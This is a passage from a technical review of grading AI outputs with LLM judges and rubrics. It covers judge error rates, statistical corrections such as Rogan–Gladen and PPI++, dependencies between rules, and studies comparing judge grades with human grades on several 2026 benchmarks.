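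Correlation between errors makes averages less precise, but it lowers the chance of rejecting a perfect table. If the same false fails always came in blocks of ten, a perfect table would have 100 chances of rejection instead of 1,000, and the grader would reject it only 9.5% of the time.

Shorter rubrics have the same problem if the judge is less accurate. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on professional spreadsheets, has a strict score that requires an answer to meet every criterion. Its 70 tasks have between 3 and 30 criteria, averaging about 11. If errors were independent and the false-fail rate were 5%, a judge would reject a perfect answer 14% of the time with three criteria, 43% with 11 and 79% with 30. Tasks with long rubrics would look harder even if the AI systems did them equally well.

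False passes affect an all-or-nothing score much less. If the judge passes 10% of bad cells and its errors are independent, an answer with three bad cells has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. All-or-nothing scoring therefore suits uses where accepting a bad answer is much worse than rejecting a good one, if someone can review the rejections.

### Bias from unequal errors

Averaging removes random error but not a consistent lean in one direction. Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad cells and fails 5% of good ones. If θ is the true share of good cells, the expected score is:

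0.95θ + 0.10(1 − θ) = 0.10 + 0.85θ

| True score | Expected measured score |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 |

On average, the judge scores an answer too high if its true score is below two-thirds and too low if it is above. At exactly two-thirds, there are half as many bad cells as good ones, and the two kinds of error cancel. Adding more cells doesn't remove this bias, because the formula describes the average result, and it holds whether or not the errors are correlated. If the judge has the same error rates for two systems, their average scores stay in the right order, but by Collot and colleagues' formula the gap between them shrinks to 85% of its true size.

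Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the formula, a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If *f* is the false-pass rate and *g* the false-fail rate:

corrected score = (measured score − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

In the example, a measured score of 0.61 becomes (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 0.60.

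The correction needs a sample of cells that both people and the judge have graded, because the judge's error rates can't be estimated from its verdicts alone. Zhu tested a possible shortcut, KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the known correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 is therefore of little use for assessing the judge unless the correct verdicts are also known.

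The human sample also adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues estimate the variance of the corrected score as:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ²*g*(1 − *g*)/*m*₁] / (1 − *f* − *g*)²

Here *p* is the measured score on *n* judged items, and people have graded *m*₀ bad and *m*₁ good items. Suppose a system's true score is 0.60 and people grade 200 of its cells, finding 80 bad and 120 good. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the 95% interval is about ±4.1 points. The 200 human grades alone would give ±6.8 points. Both figures treat the cells as independent, so the sample should come from many answers rather than a few long ones.

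Adding a poor judge's verdicts can make an estimate worse than using the human sample alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that it must be right at least 85% of the time before its corrected verdicts can improve on that sample. At 90%, it helps only for true scores between about 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers.

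Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the system it grades, no correction of its scores can cut the number of human grades needed by more than half. A rule that states the expected answer might help a judge avoid this limit, since finding a stated fact in a response is easier than knowing the fact.

### Choosing a correction

Prediction-powered inference adjusts the human grades instead of inverting the judge's error rates. It takes the average human grade on a sample of the system's answers, then adds the judge's average on all the answers minus its average on the sample. Suppose people pass 60% of the sampled cells, while the judge passes 63% of those cells and 61% of all cells. The sample seems to have been slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate is 0.60 + (0.61 − 0.63), or 0.58.

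A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the difference by a weight chosen to reduce variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that as the judge approaches guesswork, the weight approaches zero and the estimate increasingly relies on the human grades. Under the same conditions, the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable because its divisor, 1 − *f* − *g*, also approaches zero.

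The two methods fail under different conditions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of good cells differs between the sample and the answers being scored. With the judge in the example, a sample with a true score of 0.80 has an expected measured score of 0.78, so prediction-powered inference adds 0.02. Applying that adjustment to a system with a true score of 0.40 would raise its measured score from 0.44 to 0.46, further from the truth. The Rogan–Gladen correction would return 0.40.

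But the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose system A has a true score of 0.60 and the usual error rates. System B has a true score of 0.55, but its confident style leads the judge to pass 25% of its bad cells. The measured scores are 0.61 for A and 0.635 for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 0.60 and 0.63, which leaves B wrongly ahead and slightly widens its lead.

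Fiedler found a much larger error of this kind on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, its raw score was 12.7 points lower. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++, with a separate human sample for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

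This judge was unusually bad. On Gemma's answers, 1 − *f* − *g* was only 0.09, so the correction magnified any mismatch about 11 times, compared with 1.2 times in the example, where 1 − *f* − *g* was 0.85. With a good criterion judge, the correction should be much less sensitive to mismatches. But on mathematics questions where the judge was better and its measured error rates did not clearly differ between the models, the shared correction still produced a spurious gap of 8.9 points between two nearly equal systems.

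The safest design is therefore to have people grade some answers from every system in the comparison. PPI++ then seems the better default, though the Rogan–Gladen correction is useful when a developer has good evidence that error rates are stable but the share of good cells changes. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and how much they differ between systems, with intervals, and stating which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers. If the judge is poor, the developer should make a weaker claim rather than look for a more favourable correction.

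### Rules that depend on each other

A sum can mislead even if every verdict is correct, because it doesn't account for relationships between rules, such as one rule being a prerequisite for another. Suppose the rubric for the university comparison gives five points for the correct SAT percentiles, three for averaging them into a midpoint and two for flagging a conflict between sources. An answer with invented percentiles, a correctly calculated average and a flagged conflict scores 5 out of 10, including three points for a midpoint that is useless to the applicant.

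Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a method called GEAR to deal with this. A language model first draws a graph of which rules depend on which. Each rule's score is then multiplied by a factor for every rule it depends on:

*s* + (1 − *s*)λ

Here *s* is the score of the earlier rule, from 0 to 1, and λ is the share of credit that remains if that rule fails. By default λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. With a strong prerequisite, the midpoint in the example earns 0.6 points instead of 3, and the answer's total falls from 5 to 2.6. If the judge scores the percentiles 0.7 because it is unsure, the factor is 0.76, so one doubtful verdict doesn't remove all the credit for the rules that depend on it.

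λ is zero for rules that apply only in certain circumstances. For instance, a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice, but a flat sum could penalise an answer even if it gives none.

Lv and colleagues tested GEAR by training two small language models on medical, writing and legal tasks with different scoring methods. The models averaged 66.5 on the final tests with flat sums and 73.3 with GEAR. Withholding all credit whenever a prerequisite failed did worse than the flat sum, probably because it turned each error by the judge into several. Rewriting the rules to include their conditions, while keeping the flat sum, raised the average to 70.2, which is more than half of GEAR's gain.

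These results show that GEAR can make a better training signal, but not that it grades more accurately. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the rules and verdicts fixed and varied only how they were weighted and combined. Neither grouping the rules in a hierarchy nor reweighting them improved accuracy consistently, and with one judge the flat sum was most accurate. The two findings are compatible because a hierarchy need not represent prerequisites. Still, a developer should probably improve the wording of the rules before adopting a more elaborate sum.

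GEAR can only reduce the credit for a rule, so it also cannot represent two common relationships between rules. Two rules may be alternatives, such as citing university data or citing federal data when either would do. A flat sum gives only half credit to an answer that uses one. One rule may also override another, as when an answer that reports that no official figure exists should be excused from giving one. The simplest remedy is to combine alternatives into one rule and write exceptions into the wording. *GDP.xlsx* does something similar with conditional criteria that begin "If the response" and permissive ones that say what an answer "may state".

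GEAR's graph also isn't designed to prevent double counting when rules overlap. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a less informative answer about longer hours outscores a better one because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

### The limits of a fixed set of criteria

*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any finite set of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that no weighted sum of those criteria can predict better than a constant guess. The proof treats each criterion as a vector with one entry for each possible question-answer pair. A finite set of criteria can span only a limited number of dimensions, so if there are enough different pairs, some measure of quality is at right angles to all the criteria and has zero correlation with every weighted sum of them.

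Two rules and four equally common kinds of answer are enough to show this:

| Gives a forecast | Gives a margin of error | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Good |
| Yes | No | Bad |
| No | Yes | Bad |
| No | No | Good |

Suppose a forecast is useful only with its margin of error, a margin alone is confusing, and leaving out both is acceptable. Half of the answers with a forecast are good, and so are half of those without one. The same is true of the margin. A rule that checks for only one of the two therefore has no correlation with quality, and neither does any weighted sum of the two rules. But a single rule that required both or neither would grade every answer correctly. The theorem covers only weighted sums, so it does not rule out other ways of combining the same verdicts.

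The theorem also shows only that a troublesome measure of quality exists, not that anyone cares about it. Chen and colleagues go further in their survey, arguing that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric matches the true objective approaches zero. The proof assigns no probabilities to objectives, so it cannot support that claim. Gupta and colleagues present the result as an insight into how fixed criteria fail, not as proof that such criteria perform badly in real settings.

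The theory's practical lesson applies most strongly to a single rubric used for every task. Criteria such as clarity, depth and structure may barely measure whether a table of tuition fees is correct. Rules written for one question are much less prone to this problem, because their author chooses them to match what that user needs. They can still miss something important, but experts can check the particular rubric for such gaps.

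The theorem does not favour free-form judges either. A free-form judge's overall score is also a function of the question and answer, so some measure of quality has zero correlation with it. The same applies to any fixed procedure that writes new rules for each question and then returns one total. Gupta and colleagues conjecture informally that adapting the criteria can avoid the problem, but this depends on the new rules being relevant.

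## Studies that compare automated grades with human grades

Researchers estimate how often an automated judge makes errors by having people grade some of the same answers. The results range from 98% agreement on table cells to a kappa of about 0.5 on medical advice. Much of the difference comes from the grading rules and from the human graders, who often disagree with each other.

### Table cells

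Wong and colleagues took one answer from a commercial AI system for each of the 200 WideSearch questions. Human experts marked the cells right or wrong against the answer key, and the automatic grader marked the same answers with each of four judge models. The grader agreed with the experts 98.3% of the time with OpenAI's o4-mini, 98.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98.0% with GPT-4.1 and 97.8% with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6.

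Chance can't explain figures this high. Even if both graders had passed 90% of the cells, kappa would be about 0.89. But the test was unusually favourable because it used the same 200 questions that Wong and colleagues had already revised to bring automatic and human scores into line. Agreement would probably be lower on new questions that hadn't been revised this way.

The choice of judge also affects only the cells that a model grades. In the concert table, these are 40% of the cells, and code grades the rest. If that split were typical and the code made no mistakes, 2% disagreement overall would mean 5% disagreement on the model-graded cells, which would still be a good result.

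The comparison doesn't report how often two experts agree when grading the same answer, so some of the remaining 2% may be the experts' own mistakes. The keys average about 1,470 cells, and anyone checking that many is likely to make mistakes. In a table that size, 2% is about 29 cells, which is more than enough to change the verdict on the whole table.

### Two-way and three-way verdicts on prose

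An automated judge of prose has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it is good enough. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) established the approach of testing this by comparing a judge's grades with doctors' grades on individual criteria. PaperBench, from the same year, tested judges similarly on attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers.

*ResearchRubrics* adopted HealthBench's measure, macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. HealthBench's grader scored 0.709. For *ResearchRubrics*, three deep-research systems each answered the same 101 prompts, and nine experts graded the 303 reports. The experts and three judge models marked every rule as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A second analysis counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which left two possible verdicts.

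Huang and colleagues made the same comparison on their Wikipedia-based rules, using human-reviewed labels for 3,695 verdicts on 12 reports. The ranges in the table cover the three deep-research systems.

| Source | Judge | Macro F1, three verdicts | Macro F1, two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ResearchRubrics* | GPT-5 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.72–0.73 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.72–0.74 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56–0.57 | 0.72–0.76 |
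| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Two-way verdicts score higher than three-way verdicts in every row, but part of the gain is automatic. Merging two verdicts can turn a disagreement into an agreement but can't do the opposite. Random guessing also scores higher, at about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts compared with 0.33 with three. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, Gemini's best results in *ResearchRubrics* would be about 0.52 with two verdicts and 0.35 with three, which is a slightly smaller advantage than in the original scores.

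DeepSeek V4 Pro gains the most from using two verdicts instead of three. It scores lowest among Huang and colleagues' judges with three verdicts but above Qwen with two. It seems to recognise a satisfied rule about as well as the other judges do, but to differ from the human reviewers on what counts as "partially" and what counts as "not".

With two-way verdicts, a half-complete point earns nothing. In *ResearchRubrics*, Google's system scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, but the three systems ranked in the same order either way. Two-way verdicts therefore seem the better default, provided that rule writers split compound requirements so that few cells are half right.

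Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people much more closely on Huang and colleagues' rules than on those of *ResearchRubrics*. The most likely reason is that Huang and colleagues' rules each state a relation between known facts, while many of the *ResearchRubrics* rules concern the quality of the synthesis or the citations. The reports and the human graders also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. *ResearchRubrics* puts the best human agreement at least 12 to 17 points above Gemini's, which would make the human figure roughly 0.9. If so, people could apply most of the *ResearchRubrics* rules consistently, and much of the shortfall in agreement came from the judge.

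More detailed rules helped a little when people wrote the details. *ResearchRubrics* compared bare rules with versions that included short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy or study. With binary verdicts, the examples raised Gemini's macro F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points. When a language model expanded and rephrased the rules instead, the score fell by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is little better than guessing.

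*ResearchRubrics* attributes the fall in agreement to changes in meaning and emphasis. If the experts based their verdicts on the original wording, such changes would reduce agreement even with a judge that applied the new wording perfectly. The experiment is therefore better evidence against letting a model rewrite rules without checking the result than against using detailed rules.

### Agreement between people

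In two 2026 studies, several people independently graded answers against the same rules. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) used 282 questions that patients and carers had sent to a pancreatic cancer charity. Two oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists) and GPT-5 each graded answers to 40 of the questions, using 424 criteria. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) covers reports on financial questions written by commercial deep-research products. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three AI judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) gave verdicts on 4,052 rule-report pairs.

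| Study | Measure | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Kappa | 0.518 | 0.528 |
| | F1 | 0.855 | 0.838 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Percent agreement | 81.1% | 84.8% |
| | Kappa | 0.622 | 0.694 |

In the cancer study, GPT-5 agreed with the two fellows about as well as they agreed with each other, slightly better on one measure and slightly worse on the other. Agreement between the fellows was not especially high; if they were equally lenient, their kappa and F1 imply that they passed about 70% of the criteria and disagreed on about one in five.

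The two doctors disagreed despite considerable effort to make the rules clear. The design guidelines required rules that a pre-medical undergraduate could apply. Two AI graders also tested each draft rubric, and a third model rewrote the rubric if their scores for an answer differed by more than 20 points out of 100.

Disagreement among human graders limits what a comparison with them can show about an automated judge. The financial analysts in the study agreed with each other 81.1% of the time. This is the rate expected if each analyst gave the right verdict 89.4% of the time and their errors were independent, because two analysts would both be right on 79.9% of items and both wrong on 1.1%. Under those assumptions, even a perfect judge would agree with each analyst only 89.4% of the time.

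The same arithmetic shows how a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. On these assumptions, a judge that was right 94.1% of the time would match each analyst on 84.8% of items, the figure observed. But the judges and the analysts would also agree more, without being more accurate, if they shared a habit such as accepting any confident forecast as analysis. Agreement figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

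Taking a majority vote among the judges and another among the analysts removes some individual mistakes. In *FinResearchBench II*, the two majority votes matched on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.81.

The analysts were also more likely to disagree on items that split the judges. They were unanimous on 39.8% of those items, compared with 83.4% of the items on which the judges were unanimous. A developer could send the items on which the judges disagreed, about 15% of the total, to a person. This would not catch every serious error, because on 38 items all three judges gave the opposite verdict to all three analysts.

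### Scores for whole reports

People agree less about whole reports when they have no rules to apply. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) cites 68.4% agreement between human graders of reports in DeepResearch Bench, an earlier benchmark. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge compared pairs of AI-written research reports and matched 68% of 50 human preferences (95% interval 54% to 80%). Guessing would match about half. A judge is unlikely to do much better if people's preferences are this inconsistent.

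*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how much structure a judge needs to match experts. It is a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks from LG AI Research, a Korean laboratory. Its rubric has 101 items that apply to every task. The judge scores each item from 1 to 10, so they are more like narrow scales than pass-or-fail cells. Experts also wrote guidance for each task on what a good report should contain. For a report on one planning algorithm, for example, the guidance includes a proof that the method converges and a formula for how fast.

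Two specialists in the subject rated each of 45 reports from 1 to 5 for overall quality, taking an average of an hour and a half per report. Five AI judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then graded the same reports under four set-ups, each adding something to the one before. The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, but can also handle more than two graders and numerical scores.

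| Grading set-up | Spearman's rho with experts | Pairs of reports in the same order | Alpha among the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.61 | 66% | 0.46 |
| Five broad dimensions | 0.65 | 80% | 0.32 |
| 101 fixed items | 0.59 | 78% | 0.33 |
| 101 items and expert guidance | 0.71 | 84% | 0.55 |
| One expert against the other | 0.74 | 79% | – |

Without the guidance, splitting the grade into 101 items slightly reduced agreement with the experts compared with the five dimensions. It also left the judges less consistent with each other than when they gave one overall score. Adding the guidance produced the best result in every column. The guidance specifies which proof should be in the report, which a general item about sound analysis does not. This is consistent with the argument for stating the expected content in each rule.

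Han and colleagues did not test the guidance without the 101 items, so the experiment doesn't show whether the items added anything to it. The correlations are also coarse because each task had only three reports. Without ties, rho for a task could only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighbouring reports in one task changes the average over 15 tasks by about 0.03, so the improvement from 0.59 to 0.71 is equivalent to correcting about four such swaps per judge.

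The rise in pairwise agreement from 66% to 80% may be partly due to ties. Han and colleagues counted a tie as agreement only if the experts had also tied, and a judge that gives one overall score is more likely to produce ties than one whose five scores are averaged. The judges' final 84% does not show that they outperformed the experts, who reached 79%, because the judges' scores were compared with the average of two expert ratings, which varies less than either rating alone.

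*NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer match between AI judges and human graders. Its 72 tasks concern how to run language models efficiently, and each has a list of expected conclusions, acceptable alternatives, critical errors and required evidence. Two judges from different model families scored each answer against this list, with a third grader for large disagreements. Two systems researchers independently graded a sample of 36 answers.

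| Type of task | Alpha between the two people | Alpha between judges and people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and explaining evidence | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Revising a decision after new evidence | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Choosing and designing experiments | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| All | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The judges did worst on the tasks where the two people also agreed least, but with 36 answers, gaps of one or two hundredths mean little. The second column compares the average judge score with the average human score. Averaging cancels some of the individual errors on both sides, so a single judge and a single person would probably agree less.

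These alphas are much higher than the kappas in the cancer study, but that doesn't mean the judges are better. Alpha is generally higher when the answers vary widely in quality, because graders can agree on which are good and which are poor even if they disagree on details. Half of the sampled answers came from a system that averaged 0.80 on the main tasks, and half from one that averaged 0.62.

### Reviewing a judge's verdicts

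Agreement is much higher when people review a judge's verdicts instead of giving their own. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw the judge's score and reasoning for each of 254 criteria and marked them "reasonable" 97.5% of the time. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), two of its authors reviewed 60 verdicts and agreed with at least 95%, counting partial agreement as half.

These results aren't comparable with the 80% to 85% agreement in studies where people grade independently. A reviewer who reads a fluent explanation may accept a verdict they wouldn't have reached on their own. "Reasonable" is also a weaker test than "correct", since someone who would have given a report six out of ten might call a seven reasonable. Such reviews can reveal absurd verdicts, but they probably understate a judge's error rate.

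Blind grading, in which human graders don't see the judge's verdicts, avoids this problem, but the choice of statistic can still change the conclusion. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared four judges with its authors' blind labels for 100 items from humanitarian situation reports. The project plan set a threshold of 0.7 for agreement but didn't specify a statistic. All four judges passed on percent agreement, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash passed on kappa. One of the others agreed with the labels on 79% of items but had a kappa of 0.59.

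Gemini's kappa was 0.86 on reports by professionals and 0.73 on reports by AI systems. Each figure comes from only 50 items, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Still, developers grading AI-written reports should test the judge on such reports, because results on human writing may overstate how well it performs.

### Where judges and people disagree

Graders often disagree about implied content. In Zhao and colleagues' cancer study, one early rule stated only that high-dose vitamin C has no proven benefit against pancreatic or other cancers. One AI grader gave an answer 0 out of 10 because it did not mention that the evidence was inconclusive, while another gave the same answer 10 because it did not support the treatment. Both readings are defensible because the rule did not specify what the answer had to do with the fact. The revised rule requires the answer to state the point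 explicitly.

Most disagreements between judges and people in *ResearchRubrics* concerned implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed reader would expect even though the prompt didn't ask for them. This is partly because the benchmark has so many of these rules. Relative to the number of rules, disagreement was slightly more common over citations and over whether a report had drawn its sources together. Graders applying these rules have to decide how much is enough, and two careful readers can decide differently.

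The judge and the human graders disagreed less about mandatory rules than about optional ones. Mandatory rules have the largest weights, so the total scores may agree more closely than the individual verdicts do.

Citations are also difficult to grade because the evidence is outside the report. In Han and colleagues' study, two people checked whether cited sources supported 100 claims and agreed with a kappa of 0.80, so the question was fairly clear. The cheap automatic checker chosen for large-scale use was right on only 77.0% of the claims. People had marked 82 claims as supported and 5 as unsupported, so a checker that accepted all 87 would have been right on 94% of them.

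But the checker was right 88.5% of the time on a second set of claims, which included false ones made by changing numbers or reversing meanings. It seems to err mainly by rejecting sound claims, probably because it reads only the two passages that best match each claim. Reading four passages raised accuracy on the original claims to 79.3% but cost about 35% more.

Errors that take specialist knowledge to spot are harder to catch with a rubric. Zhao and colleagues found an answer that described Abraxane, a chemotherapy drug, as a targeted therapy. The rubrics often had no rule against such errors, because their writers could not foresee every false statement. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score of the 22 models, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than other OpenAI models.

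Zhao and colleagues therefore added a separate check that flagged a claim only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, after searching the web, both judged it false. In a manual review of 100 answers, this check had a false positive rate of 5.8% and a false negative rate of 3.2%. Those rates measure how well the models detected factual errors, not how well GPT-5 applied the rubric.

### Faults that both graders share

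A person and an AI judge that apply the same faulty rule can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If an answer key gives the wrong opening date for a museum, both will mark the correct date wrong. Such errors are easy to make in large tables. Ten people each filled in two WideSearch tables alone, with any tools they liked and no time limit, and their average item F1 against the keys was 82.4%. Wong and colleagues needed several annotators and repeated searches to compile those keys. A key compiled with less work could contain many mistakes without lowering the agreement between a judge and the people who graded with it.

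The rubric can also affect scores more than the judge does. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the guidelines and sample answers that the doctors had used and had it write a second set of rubrics. Average scores were 17.9 points higher under these rubrics than under the doctors', and the score for xAI's Grok-4 rose from 80.4% to 95.2%. Even a judge that made no mistakes could therefore give the same answers very different scores under the two sets. The ranking of the models changed much less, with 18 of the 22 moving by at most one place.

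Selecting rules by judge agreement doesn't ensure that they are correct. *FinResearchBench II* began with 14,450 AI-written rules and kept the 3,687 on which all three judges agreed for all ten reports. It then dropped rules that every report passed or every report failed, which left 2,600. The paper calls these rules "gold", which it defines as reproducible and informative, not proven correct. A rule that required a false revenue figure could remain after both steps, since judges can easily agree on whether a report contains a number. The agreement test may also discard sound rules about the quality of an argument because they are harder to apply consistently.

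People can find such faults only by examining the rules or by grading without them. Guha Neogi and colleagues examined the rules and removed six items that rewarded using tools over using evidence. Han and colleagues had experts rate each report as a whole, so their ratings could expose a poor rubric as well as a poor judge, whereas having people apply only the existing rules tests just the judge.

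## Experiments that change the grading method and keep the answers fixed

The studies in the previous section used different answers, rules and human graders, so comparing their results reveals little about the grading methods. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by grading the same answers in two or more ways. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026, and their results at first seem to conflict. Checklists and separate calls for each rule made judges more consistent and apparently more accurate. But in tests by the research organisation RAND, a single prompt containing the whole rubric usually came closest to the experts' scores.

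### Replacing broad scores with a checklist

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports the largest gain in consistency. Its benchmark has 12,553 unanswered biomedical research questions, so there is no answer key. The Spearman correlation between AI judges was 0.35 when they scored answers on a few broad dimensions and 0.82 when they used a checklist written for each question.

A language model drafts each checklist before grading starts, and it then stays fixed. One question asks whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Its checklist has seven criteria:

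| Type | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Better sleep, or certain sleep drugs, as an experimental way to increase clearance | 3 |
| Mention | The position of a protein called AQP4 as a target | 2 |
| Acknowledge | No treatment aimed at this system has entered trials for Alzheimer's | 3 |
| Acknowledge | Increasing clearance may not be enough to alter the disease | 3 |
| Support | Cites real preclinical evidence | 2 |
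| Avoid | Claiming that such treatments are proven in people | 3 |
| Avoid | Inventing trial results or citations | 2 |

The judge gives each criterion 1, 0.5 or 0, and the score is the weighted average. An answer counts as solving the question if it scores at least 0.5. An empty answer would score 5/18, or 0.28, because it avoids both errors. An answer that also covered sleep drugs and partly met the evidence criterion would score 9/18, or 0.5, and count as a solution without acknowledging either uncertainty.

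The rise from 0.35 to 0.82 shows that the judges became more consistent, but it doesn't show whether they became more accurate. Jeong has not yet compared the checklist scores with experts' grades and gives no sample size for the two correlations. The judges could also agree on a faulty criterion. The model that drafted the checklists used AI-written reference answers as background, and about 74% of the citations in those answers did not support the claim they were attached to. Jeong never grades against those citations, but other errors in the reference answers could still have affected the criteria.

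In another part of the same study, two judges agreed with each other much more than with a person. They decided whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them, and the kappa between their verdicts was 0.755. A non-expert then labelled 50 of the citations without seeing those verdicts, and the kappas with the two judges were 0.29 and 0.51. The sample deliberately included many disputed citations, which lowers those two figures, and the judges may sometimes have been right. But a developer who knew only how well the judges agreed with each other would have been too confident in them.

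The switch to checklists changed several things at once: the judges received criteria specific to the question, gave narrower verdicts and all worked from the same list. Han and colleagues' results suggest that the specific content matters most, because their list of 101 general items made judges more consistent only when it came with guidance on the particular question.

Some of the gain may also come from very poor answers. On the hardest questions, some AI systems gave up without using their search tools. According to Jeong, judges tend to give such answers some credit for fluent writing when they score broad dimensions, but little when they use a checklist. If the sample contained many such answers, separating them from real attempts would raise the correlation even if the judges still disagreed about the rest.

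### One rule per call or all rules at once

Once a rubric exists, a developer can send the judge every rule in one call or make a separate call for each. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, compared the two on rules about whether an AI system had followed its instructions, such as whether a list ran from the oldest item to the newest. They also varied whether the judge gave a reason before its verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy for two judges:

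| Calls | Reason first? | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules in one | No | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| All rules in one | Yes | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One per rule | No | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One per rule | Yes | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Separate calls raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points, and giving reasons raised it by 7 to 9. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to miss rules when it checks many at once. Separate calls may also reduce halo effects, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them in its main runs.

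However, Pan and colleagues chose and labelled their test items in a way that favours separate calls. Four models, including GPT-4.1, first judged all the rules for an answer in one call. Pan and colleagues discarded the rules on which all four agreed, and the models then judged the rest one at a time. If they now agreed, their shared verdict became the correct label and the item joined an "easy" set. If they still disagreed, two other models read their reasons, and the item joined a "hard" set if those two reached the same verdict.

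The four models therefore disagreed on every item in the easy set when they judged all the rules together in the first round, and agreed when they judged the rules separately in the second. At least one of the four first-round verdicts must contradict the final label, so the models' average accuracy in that round cannot exceed 75%. In the second round it is 100% by definition. This would happen even if separate calls had no advantage and the verdicts varied at random between rounds. Reversing the order of the rounds would have favoured judging all the rules in a single call.

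The hard set is fairer because the four models disagreed in both rounds, so the same 75% limit applies to each. The advantage of separate calls is much smaller there. These figures are for judges that gave reasons:

| Test items | Judge | One call per rule | All rules in one call | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 79.8% | 16.0 points |
| Easy | Qwen2.5-32B | 88.0% | 77.2% | 10.8 points |
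| Hard | GPT-4.1 | 63.2% | 59.0% | 4.2 points |
| Hard | Qwen2.5-32B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 5.2 points |

GPT-4.1's 95.7% largely measures how often it repeats its own earlier verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B was not used for the labelling, and its advantage also halves on the hard items. Even there, some bias towards separate calls may remain, because the two models that decided the labels were given reasons written one rule at a time.

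The hard set also has exceptions to the general pattern. Both judges did better with a single call on rules that came from a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), by 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 6 for Qwen. Two people who checked 160 of the labels across both sets agreed with 85% of them, so there may be enough label errors to make a gap of four or five points unreliable.

The average gain over a whole rubric is probably smaller still. Pan and colleagues started with 20,685 rules and kept 3,486, or 17%. They dropped many of the others because four models already agreed on them in a single call. If separate calls improved accuracy by 12 points on the rules they kept and made no difference to the rest, the overall gain would be about two points. But the original rubrics averaged only about five rules each, and a judge that has to apply 50 rules to a long report in one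 call, as in DeepResearch Bench II, may miss more of them.

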